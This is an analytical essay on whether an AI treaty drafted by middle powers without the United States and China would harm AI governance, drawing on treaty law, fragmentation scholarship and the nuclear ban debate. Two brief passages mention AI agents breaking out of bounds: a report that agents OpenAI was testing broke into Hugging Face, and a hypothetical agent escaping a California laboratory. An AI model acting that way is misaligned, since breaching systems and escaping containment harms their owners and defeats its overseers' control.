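# Arguments that an AI treaty excluding the superpowers would harm AI governance

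## The proposal for an AI treaty without the United States and China

A coalition treaty on artificial intelligence would be a binding agreement that a group of states drafts and joins without the United States or China, the two superpowers whose companies build most of the world's leading AI systems. No such treaty exists, but during 2026 politicians and researchers, many of them in Canada and Europe, began to argue that other countries should write common AI rules without waiting for the superpowers. A few of their proposals called for a treaty. Critics usually object that such a treaty would achieve nothing because it would leave out the countries that matter, and some argue that it could do harm.

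### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty passes through four stages. Delegates first negotiate and adopt a text, which commits nobody. Each government then decides whether to sign, and a signature obliges the state only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state formally accepts the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, usually after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once it meets a condition set in its text, typically a number of ratifications, and until then even states that have ratified it need not carry it out.

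When drafters set the conditions for a treaty to enter into force, they decide which states' consent is essential. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons required ratification by any fifty states and reached that number in little more than three years. A coalition treaty on AI would have to follow the second pattern. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the most detailed proposal of this kind, recommends that the agreement take effect once its signatories account for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population.

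The population half of that rule is hard to meet. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, suggests that a natural membership would be the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, minus the United States. The populations in his table add up to about 1.1 billion, while a fifth of humanity is more than 1.6 billion. To reach a fifth, such a coalition would need India or several populous countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

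Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them. Some treaty rules become customary law and bind other states too, but this requires widespread practice, and a state that objects from the start is generally exempt. A coalition treaty therefore could not require the American government to inspect a laboratory in California. It could require its parties to pass laws that apply to American companies selling in their territory, and most coalition proposals depend on this indirect route.

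### Two superpowers and an ill-defined middle

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models while the rest of the world released 13. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean government figures of 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea in 2025. Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion that year, more than 23 times the reported Chinese sum, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. So the laboratories that matter most to any rule on frontier AI (the most capable general systems of the day) are under the jurisdiction of two governments that would not be parties to a coalition treaty.

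Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry on the scale of the United States' or China's, such as Canada, Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the members of the European Union. There is no agreed list. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* estimates that perhaps ten or fifteen members of the G20 easily qualify, and adds that some people in Brazil and India aspire to a higher status. These states also do not share a programme. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis pointed out in GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* that two middle powers can still disagree about a great deal. Such disagreement may not matter much in a loose partnership, but it matters in a treaty because every party has to ratify the same text.

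### Why the idea gained ground in 2026

The phrase "middle powers" recently became popular because of one speech, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), gave at the World Economic Forum in January. In *Davos 2026*, he said that the rules-based international order had ended and described how Canada was building strategic autonomy in response. He argued that middle powers had to act together because those not at the table were "on the menu". According to the text in Asian Century Institute's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney at Davos 2026*, he said Canada was cooperating on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning dominant states and the giant cloud companies. He does not mention a treaty in that passage. In March, he told the Australian parliament that AI was one of five subjects for separate coalitions,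 alongside defence, rare earths, trade and financial markets. Emerson connects this with what Europeans call variable geometry, in which different groups of states go ahead on different subjects and no single institution covers them all.

Frustration with voluntary agreements also encouraged the proposal. Since 2023, a series of AI summits had ended in non-binding declarations. Covi Franklin (2026), arguing in February for middle-power rules, thought the series had started promisingly at Bletchley Park in England but made less convincing progress afterwards. Critics had faulted the 2025 Paris summit for boosterism, and Franklin expected little better from Delhi. A separate series on military AI also struggled. ThePrint reported that at A Coruña in Spain that month, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed twenty non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China did. About 60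 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at the earlier meetings. Michael Horowitz, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, concluded that middle powers appeared to have to lead the conversation or go without guardrails.

In June the American government ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. The episode showed how exposed America's allies were. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls it a stark reminder that much of the world depends on Washington's whims for access to frontier AI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging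 Face, a platform where developers share models, which gave governments a concrete safety failure to point to.

In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two political leaders from twenty countries and the European Union signed it, and it remained open to others. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain and France had not signed at the launch, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Within days Washington and Beijing announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". An Indian commentary, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), compared the two initiatives and complained that the superpowers had created an exclusive forum for themselves. In November UN talks on autonomous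 weapons ended with an agreement to continue for two more years, after seven countries had unsuccessfully proposed negotiations on a rule book. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

None of this produced a strong coalition. Nine months after Davos, the Hindustan Times described the response to Carney as "distinctly patchy". Gideon Rachman was more pessimistic in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), arguing that smaller nations already depend dangerously on the great powers and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

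### What a coalition could write

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would ask of outsiders.

Shared safety standards would be the least demanding option. Under the September statement, companies would test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, while governments would coordinate their standards and report serious incidents to one another. A coalition could make these measures binding on its members, but the statement itself is not binding. Its most ambitious proposal, an international institution to set standards and enable verification, is addressed to all UN member states, including the superpowers. The statement is therefore not a draft coalition treaty, though both critics and supporters could see it as a step towards one.

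Market-access conditions would put more pressure on AI companies. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a commentary that PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes, want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members to open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent audits. Franklin makes a similar case, with legal liability that would follow a company across borders. A company would compare the cost of compliance with the revenue it would lose by staying away, and if maintaining one safe version is cheaper than maintaining two, it may apply the coalition's rules everywhere. There is some precedent, as Brookings grants that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But Brookings also calls regulation without independent capability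 "dependence management", and the June episode shows why. A market condition works only while the buyer can do without the product, and the US government can cut off supply regardless of what the company wants.

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to agree on a set of red lines, which would prohibit particular systems or activities, before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. In a coalition without frontier laboratories, the red lines would restrain few domestic developers, so their value would lie in how members committed to respond when an outsider crossed one. Members might protest, withdraw access to their markets or impose sanctions.

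The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on superintelligence, usually understood as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* combines such a ban with trade restrictions on countries that do not join. It is the only one of these proposals that sets out a binding agreement made without the superpowers at the start, so critics have few actual drafts to respond to. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers achieve most when they do not confront the major powers directly, and that their chances are better on narrower issues. This is a reason to doubt the broader proposals.

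### Clubs that pool computing power

Much of what is called middle-power cooperation on AI involves no rules. ECFR proposes a club led by the European Union in which members would run joint research programmes and share data and computing facilities. Europe, for instance, would open its planned AI "gigafactories" (supercomputer sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips) to partners that pay a share and offer access to their own machines. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that such "bridge powers" could build competitive frontier models together, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Brookings doubts that any coalition can match the superpowers' spending and would concentrate on robotics and industrial AI instead.

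Capability clubs of this kind need contracts and budgets, and perhaps a small founding agreement, but they set no standard that a foreign laboratory would have to meet. ECFR deliberately leaves regulation for later. It observes that most middle powers currently put innovation first, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch approach. This is a problem for supporters of a coalition treaty, since including India is the easiest way for a treaty to cover a fifth of the world's population. Enthusiasm for middle-power AI projects is therefore also weak evidence of support for middle-power AI rules.

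### The route through Washington and Beijing

The main alternative is an agreement led by the superpowers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft of one in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and can later admit others. Its core is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither. Because large training runs need thousands of expensive specialized chips, inspectors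 could enforce the limit by locating the chips and watching their use. Later articles cover dispute settlement, amendment and orderly withdrawal (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

Scher and colleagues put the two governments at the head of the coalition because countries that did not halt would catch up with those that did. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would likely catch up in a couple of years. A halt therefore has to become global eventually, and they expect that a coalition led by both superpowers could bring in nearly every other state through influence, benefits such as access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

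The middle-power ban has much the same goal as MIRI's draft. The proposal presents the coalition as a complement to a verification scheme such as the one in Articles IV to IX of that draft, and covers how states could press others into joining such a scheme when few want it at first. The two proposals differ on who has to move first. MIRI's approach requires the US and Chinese governments to become convinced of the danger, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. The coalition can start without that conviction, but its approach assumes that countries with little control over frontier AI can build up enough economic pressure to change the superpowers' minds.

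### The nuclear precedent and the four charges

Critics of the coalition route cite a nuclear precedent. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five recognized nuclear-armed states commit to negotiating towards disarmament, while all other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Nearly every country has joined. In 2017, states without nuclear weapons, impatient with the pace of disarmament, drafted and adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban, which forbids all its parties to have such weapons. It entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members. Its opponents say that it has weakened the NPT.

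Few authors have made the full case against an AI coalition treaty, and parts of it come from that nuclear dispute. The case consists of four objections. A coalition treaty would fragment AI governance into overlapping, competing or conflicting sets of rules. It would antagonize the United States and China, whose cooperation any effective regime will eventually need. It would take diplomats' time and political attention away from forums that include both superpowers. And it would lead the public to believe, wrongly, that the danger was under control.

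## The difference between a treaty that fails and a treaty that does harm

All four charges conclude that a coalition treaty would harm AI governance, meaning that governance would be worse off with the treaty than without it. People easily confuse the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the treaty, with the situation before it. If relations between governments were already deteriorating and would have continued to, the treaty caused only the additional damage. Before a treaty exists, nobody knows what will happen with or without it, so we have to compare expectations, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

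Two complaints sound similar to the claim that a treaty would do harm, but they are weaker. One is the usual objection that the treaty would achieve nothing, which would leave the world much as it would have been without it. The other is that a treaty with the superpowers would be better. Hardly anyone disputes this, and even supporters of a middle-power ban want the superpowers to join eventually. But a better treaty is a reason to oppose a worse one only if the worse one makes the better one less likely.

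Diplomats may spend two years on a coalition text, but that wasted effort makes the treaty harmful only if they would otherwise have done something more useful. If their governments would have sent them to another summit that ended in a declaration, the treaty did little harm.

### How critics get from "useless" to "harmful"

Critics often argue that a treaty will fail and then conclude that it does harm. Critics of the nuclear ban made both claims. When the UN conference adopted the ban in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France objected that it would not eliminate a single nuclear weapon (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*) and said they would never join (TASS, *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*). The Dutch delegates, who had taken part in the negotiations, warned that the ban could undermine the NPT. Unchanged arsenals would confirm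 the three powers' complaint, but the Dutch claim needs evidence that the NPT works less well than it would have without the ban.

In *The Nuclear Ban Treaty*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, George Perkovich (2017) expects the ban to be inadequate to its objectives and thinks it "may even undermine the prospects of nuclear disarmament". Much of his argument concerns inadequacy. He finds it hard to see how the ban would stop a leader from using nuclear weapons in crises such as a Russian attack on Estonia or an Indian advance into Pakistan. He adds that the ban would do no harm in these crises, except that democracies might feel more obliged than dictatorships to respect it, which would favour the side that cared less about norms. He also worries that a public debate could strengthen governments' reliance on nuclear weapons, since opinion in countries such as France, India and South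 Korea would probably not favour the ban. Both are ways the ban could do harm, but Perkovich offers them as possibilities, and his evidence of inadequacy does not make them more likely.

The same step appears in the debate about AI. In The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a defence and technology adviser argues that an AI regime cannot succeed without China, whose open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. This is a reason to expect a regime without China to be weak. The adviser also predicts that such a regime would become a Western club and prompt a rival Chinese bloc with its own standards, which would be a harm. But the article gives no evidence that exclusion would produce the bloc, and China has already proposed a world AI cooperation organization when there was no coalition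 treaty to react to. The adviser still wants middle powers to build something that both superpowers can join later, so the objection is more to a closed treaty than to an early one.

Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* separates failure from harm, under the headings "It Doesn't Really Work" and "In Fact, It Hurts". He discusses the AI safety movement's lobbying and its support for national laws as well as treaties. He argues that this approach doesn't work because delays and political pressure have weakened the EU's AI Act, and because no American government will let another country dictate its AI policy. He says it does harm because advocates announced that they were using foreign laws and treaties to constrain the United States. In his account, this made such treaties harder to get, and American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the charge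 of importing European rules.

This is the clearest argument for harm that a writer on AI has made, but it rests on Leicht's reading of the political mood, and he names no agreement that failed for this reason. It is also mainly about publicity, so it would apply even to a loud campaign that never produced a treaty, and less to a treaty that its drafters presented as common product standards.

### A break-even example

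To illustrate the definition, suppose an inclusive agreement, one that both superpowers join, would be worth 100 units of better governance and has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected value is 10. Suppose also that a coalition treaty is worth 5 units for certain. If the two values simply add, the coalition treaty does harm only if it lowers the chance of the inclusive agreement from 10% to below 5%.

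| Chance of inclusive agreement without the coalition treaty | Chance with it | Expected value without | Expected value with | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 15 | gain of 5 |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | 10 | none |
| 10% | 3% | 10 | 8 | loss of 2 |
| 2% | 0% | 2 | 5 | gain of 3 |
| 10% | 12% | 10 | 17 | gain of 7 |

In general, the treaty does harm when the fall in the chance of an inclusive agreement, multiplied by that agreement's value, exceeds the treaty's own value. Here the chance has to fall by more than five percentage points. If it was only 2% to begin with, it cannot fall that far, so the treaty does more good than harm even if it reduces the chance to zero. If the treaty raises the chance, it does not cause this harm at all. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* relies on this last possibility.

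The relevant comparison is between the 5 and the part of the expected 10 that the coalition treaty puts at risk. People who object that an inclusive treaty would be better are instead comparing the 5 with the 100.

The result is sensitive to the value assigned to the coalition treaty. If the treaty is worth 1, it does harm when it lowers the chance of an inclusive agreement by just over one percentage point. If it is worth nothing, any reduction in that chance does harm. The assumption that the values add matters less. If an inclusive agreement would make the coalition treaty redundant, the treaty's value of 5 counts only when no inclusive agreement follows, and the break-even chance of an inclusive agreement rises from 5% to about 5.3%.

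### What every version of the argument has to show

However critics think a coalition treaty would do harm, their argument needs three premises: that an agreement including the superpowers is attainable, that the coalition treaty makes it less likely, and that this loss outweighs the good the treaty does. If the harm were to something else, such as American domestic law, the same premises would have to hold for that.

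Whether an agreement is attainable depends on which one a critic means. A modest one is already under way. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said in September that the new US-China dialogue would meet by November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent later said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

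A binding limit on AI development looks much less likely. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The R Street Institute, an American think tank, supports talks with China but warns in *AI Dialogue with China* that other countries could exploit enforceable limits on American companies to catch up. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that Chatham House researchers expect meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

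Critics therefore cannot combine the modest agreement's probability with the ambitious one's value. An incident channel might be nearly certain and worth 3 on the scale above, while a verified limit on training might be worth 100 but have a 2% chance. Their expected values are then about 3 and 2, so a coalition treaty worth 5 would roughly make up for ending the chance of both.

If Leicht is right that no American government will accept limits from abroad, a coalition treaty may achieve little, but it is also unlikely to do much harm, because there is little prospect of a US agreement for it to prevent. A critic could reply that the United States would refuse rules written by others but accept rules it negotiated with China. The critic would then have to show that a coalition treaty makes a US-China agreement less likely.

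It is hard to show that a treaty lowered the odds of an agreement that includes the superpowers. The best evidence would be a negotiation that nearly succeeded and then collapsed, with participants blaming the treaty both in private records and in public. Public statements alone are weaker evidence, because a government that doesn't want to negotiate can blame the coalition without consequence.

Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call came out the next day, and Trump and Xi still agreed to the dialogue later that week. The call did not stop the dialogue, and it probably did not cause it either, since the pledge came first. This is weak evidence about how a treaty would affect such talks, because the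 call binds nobody and threatens no sanctions.

Drafting choices may affect the odds too. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hoped that the call would build momentum and attract more players, according to a Politico interview that enikos.gr's *AI* relayed. He preferred an institution within the UN framework but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone. Supporters of international "red lines" argue that governments will need a framework to rely on once AI becomes politically urgent, a view Leicht reports without accepting. If Chatham House is right about crises, much depends on whether a coalition text would serve as a ready draft at such a moment or as an obstacle.

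The gain from a coalition treaty depends on what the treaty would change by itself. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and none of these jurisdictions outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A treaty with such a duty would therefore add to the law of almost every member.

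It is less clear whether the coalition treaty would change the models. One view that Schwab and colleagues report is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only where the law demands it, because it has already done the expensive work of building the model. Another is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company would find it cheaper to follow them worldwide than to customize the model for each market. If the second view is right, the coalition treaty is worth more, so it would have to do more damage to the chance of an inclusive agreement before it did harm overall.

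### Cause or symptom

When a rift appears around the same time as a coalition treaty, it is hard to tell whether the treaty caused it. States usually draft such treaties because inclusive talks have stalled, and stalled talks may well get worse on their own, so the treaty and the rift would occur together even if the treaty had no effect. Perkovich attributes the nuclear ban largely to the nuclear-armed states' failure to pursue disarmament, which he thinks made support for a ban "nearly inevitable", and he writes of rifts that the ban "highlighted". Yet he also expects the ban to drive wedges between democratic allies, and a treaty can both result from a rift and widen it.

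The rift over military AI arose without a treaty. Most of the countries at the A Coruña summit declined to endorse its principles, and several attendees blamed tensions between the United States and its European allies, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. Uncertainty about the future of those relations had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. If a coalition treaty had been open for signature at the time, critics could easily have blamed it for the refusals.

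Using the earlier numbers, suppose the chance of an inclusive agreement falls from 10% to 4% in the years after a coalition treaty. A before-and-after comparison suggests harm, because the expected value fell from 10 to 9 (4 from the remaining chance of an inclusive agreement and 5 from the treaty). But if the chance would have fallen to 7% without the treaty, the treaty caused only three of the six percentage points, and the world is better off with it, because the expected value would otherwise have been 7.

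Several observations could help show whether a treaty caused a rift or was a symptom of it. A rift that opened before anyone proposed the treaty must have other causes as well. If similar negotiations without a rival treaty deteriorate just as fast, the treaty is probably not the main problem. A sudden change of position over one of the treaty's terms would suggest that the treaty is a cause, for instance if a superpower left safety talks after the coalition adopted a sanctions clause.

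### When early harm leads to later good

A coalition treaty could do harm for five years and good afterwards. UN talks on cyber security followed a roughly similar course, according to The Indian Express. After an expert group deadlocked in 2017, the General Assembly set up two parallel processes in 2018, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 voluntary norms in 2021, and a permanent UN mechanism has since replaced the Russian-sponsored process. The split looked lasting in 2019, but by 2026 it looked more temporary. Neither process was a coalition treaty, so the comparison applies only to timing.

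The definition covers the whole course of events, so damage in the early years isn't enough to show that a treaty does harm overall. Suppose a treaty makes governance worse by 2 units a year for five years and better by 1 unit a year after that. The total loss is 10 units at the end of the fifth year, and the treaty breaks even at the end of the fifteenth. A critic who calls the treaty harmful in year six is right about its record so far, and a supporter who expects it to do good overall may also be right.

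An AI treaty may not have fifteen years. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe or of one country gaining an irreversible lead, after which the treaty makes no difference. Later years then count for less, because the treaty may no longer matter by then. The expected loss over the first five years is about 8.2 units, and the expected gain from all later years is only about 5.9, so the treaty does harm overall. With the other figures unchanged, it would do more good than harm if the yearly risk were below about 8%. People who expect superintelligence within a few years should therefore worry more about early damage than people who expect it in several decades, even if they agree about what the treaty would do each year.

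## The claim that a coalition treaty would fragment the rules

Critics who worry about fragmentation start from the fact that a few companies sell the same AI models across most of the world, while each government makes rules only for its own territory. They argue that AI needs common rules and that a coalition treaty would add a rival set. States and companies could then choose the weakest set, and governments would find it hard to merge the sets afterwards. Nobody has made this whole argument against a coalition treaty in particular. It combines complaints about AI governance in general with scholarship on environmental treaties, where the debate is older.

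Zelli and van Asselt (2013), in *The Institutional Fragmentation of Global Environmental Governance*, use "fragmentation" to mean the growing diversity of norms, treaties and organizations that address one issue, and the difficulty of coordinating them. Their definition includes private standards and leaves open whether the diversity is harmful. According to *Institutional Fragmentation*, an overview of the field, many studies confuse the analysis of fragmentation with the question of whether one central regime would be better. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI because the word "fragmentation" sounds harmful.

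### How the harm is supposed to happen

Common rules matter much more to a ban on superintelligence than to a treaty on disclosure. Governments seem to manage with different rules on transparency. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, reports that APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies, relies on officials who keep authority over AI-assisted decisions, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them. He thinks both approaches let people examine and contest decisions, which he calls "functional equivalence". But if twenty states cap the size of training runs and one does not, a company can build a dangerous model in that one country, and people in the other twenty share the risk.

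The claim that companies would pick the weakest rules comes mostly from experience with voluntary ones. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, warns that companies can choose which guidelines to follow when none are binding, and she fears a race to the bottom. But a company that wants to sell in two territories with binding laws on market access has to comply with both, which means meeting the stricter law where they overlap. It can still choose where to train its models and which markets to leave.

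A coalition treaty gives states another option, but they can already choose to have no rules at all, so it cannot lower the minimum. It could do harm if a government joined it in place of a stricter agreement that it would otherwise have joined. This seems unlikely, because coalition proposals usually ask for more than the superpowers are willing to accept. The more likely danger is that a state outside the coalition responds by setting up a bloc with laxer rules. Critics have predicted such a bloc, but as the earlier discussion of The Indian Express' article showed, they have not shown that exclusion would cause it.

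The claim that merger is hard has better support. Turbov argues that the frameworks governments establish today become the baselines for judging later proposals, although he means this as a reason for Western governments to take part. Amendment rules can also make merger difficult. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first binding treaty on AI. Under that treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), an approved amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If the treaty had thirty parties, a single reluctant parliament could block a merger that depended on an amendment.

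### Degrees of fragmentation

Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, judge the degree of fragmentation by how closely the institutions on a subject are linked, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the important states support the same institutions. They call fragmentation synergistic when nearly all countries belong to a core institution and the others fit closely around it. It is cooperative when the links are looser and some important states stay outside the core, but the norms do not clash. It is conflictive when different major states back largely unconnected institutions with contradictory norms.

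| Degree | Example from the environmental literature | A coalition treaty that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | The 1985 ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol | A protocol to a UN framework treaty that both superpowers have joined |
| Cooperative | The UN climate convention, which the United States joined, and the Kyoto Protocol, which it never ratified | A treaty on testing and incident reports, open to all states, whose parties stay active in UN talks |
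| Conflictive | Biodiversity and trade rules on rights over plant genetic resources | A ban on superintelligence with sanctions on outsiders, while the superpowers agree on rules that permit its development |

No core AI institution binds both superpowers today, so a coalition treaty could not be synergistic yet. Whether it would be cooperative or conflictive depends partly on its drafters and partly on how outsiders respond. For example, a treaty that barred untested models from its members' markets might coexist with American policy for years, but it would become conflictive if Washington persuaded some members to sign trade agreements that forbid such restrictions.

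Biermann and colleagues conclude that moderate fragmentation can bring significant costs and significant benefits, while higher degrees are likely to make governance perform worse. This is a judgement based on weighing competing hypotheses, with climate policy as the illustration, and not a measured effect. If they are right, critics need to show that a coalition treaty would produce the higher, conflictive degree of fragmentation, not just that it would add another institution.

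### Scholars for and against a single regime

Drawing on the history of other international regimes, Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that a central institution would be efficient and politically powerful, but might be slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to secure participation while making stringent rules. A coalition treaty gives up participation by the two most important states to get stricter rules, or at least earlier ones. Cihon and colleagues do not come down for or against centralisation. They think the outcome depends on how an institution is designed, and they recommend watching whether the present arrangements organize themselves or prove inadequate.

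Robert Keohane and David Victor gave the best-known defence of loose arrangements in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a set of linked institutions on one subject with no overall hierarchy. Keohane and Victor argued that a single comprehensive climate regime was unrealistic because governments' interests differed too much, and that a looser set of institutions could adapt more easily to new circumstances and different problems. They defended only some regime complexes, and proposed standards for judging them, including coherence, accountability and fairness.

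Their defence carries over to only some AI rules. Greenhouse gases add up, so a group of countries that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little even if others do nothing. The same is roughly true of rules against discriminatory hiring software, which protect people in the countries that adopt them. But if the danger is that one laboratory builds a system nobody can control, rules for all the other laboratories may make little difference. A loose set of institutions could still help by building expertise or putting pressure on outsiders, but its members would not benefit in proportion to their effort.

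In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue that fragmentation serves powerful states. These states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones because narrow agreements make it harder for weaker states to trade support across issues and build lasting coalitions. Powerful states can also move a subject to a new venue when the old one becomes too responsive to weaker members. This argument complicates the case both for and against a coalition treaty on AI. The treaty would add a venue, and the superpowers could respond by settling more between themselves. But it would also be an attempt by weaker states to combine, which Benvenisti and Downs think fragmentation makes difficult.

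The negotiations at the Council of Europe show that a powerful state can weaken a common text too. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs them from interviews and documents. The United States was an observer without a vote, yet it and the European Commission dominated the talks. American negotiators insisted that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including work that companies do for public agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported them, and the final text lets each party decide how to deal with other private activity. The Americans also wanted the treaty to cover national security, but the Europeans refused. Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty.

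### What the law does when two treaties disagree

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties limits how much legal confusion a coalition treaty could cause. Under that article, a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, so a coalition could not amend or cancel an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers successive treaties on the same subject (English text in Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987). If a treaty says it is subject to another, the other prevails. If all the parties to an earlier treaty have joined a later one, the earlier treaty applies only where it is compatible with the later. If only some have joined, the same rule applies between states that belong to both treaties. Between a state that belongs to both and a state that belongs to only one, the treaty they share applies.

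These rules make a later merger easier than critics suggest, at least on paper. If forty states conclude a coalition treaty and all of them later join an inclusive agreement with both superpowers, the incompatible parts of the coalition treaty would give way automatically, so nobody would have to repeal it first. Stricter coalition rules could survive if the inclusive agreement only set a minimum. A merger is harder if five of the forty refuse to join, because the other thirty-five would still owe them every obligation in the coalition treaty. Legal rules also don't remove political obstacles, such as a government's reluctance to give up rules it fought for.

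Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies when some parties to a treaty want to change its rules among themselves. They may do so if the treaty permits it. If the treaty neither permits nor prohibits this, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or obligations, or depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Article 41 would not restrict a coalition at present because there is no inclusive AI treaty. It would matter if the superpowers concluded a treaty first, brought the middle powers into it, and some middle powers then wanted stricter limits.

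The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. EPIL's encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains that the convention applies only to treaties between states. If the EU joined a coalition treaty in its own name, the relevant text would be a separate convention for international organizations, which has very similar rules on successive treaties.

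### One state with two reporting duties

Suppose Canada ratifies the Council of Europe's convention, which requires a report on implementation within two years and periodic reports after that. Canada then joins a coalition treaty that requires an annual report on model testing and a notice to all members within 72 hours of learning about a serious incident. These duties differ in content and timing, and the reports go to different bodies, but Canada can satisfy them all by sending more documents. Some officials may be too busy to do the extra paperwork well, but the duties do not legally conflict.

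Suppose Canada also has an earlier agreement with the United States, under which the two governments share reports of incidents at their laboratories and promise not to pass them on without consent. An AI agent escapes from a laboratory in California. The United States tells Canada but refuses to let it inform anyone else. The coalition treaty obliges Canada to tell Brazil, a fellow member, within 72 hours, so Canada can't comply with both agreements.

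Article 30 does not resolve Canada's conflict. The confidentiality agreement applies between Canada and the United States because it is the only one of the two that both have joined. The coalition treaty applies between Canada and Brazil for the same reason. Both of Canada's promises are valid, and it will be responsible for whichever one it breaks. If it shares the information with Brazil, the United States may stop sharing reports, and the treaty would then have caused a loss of cooperation with a superpower.

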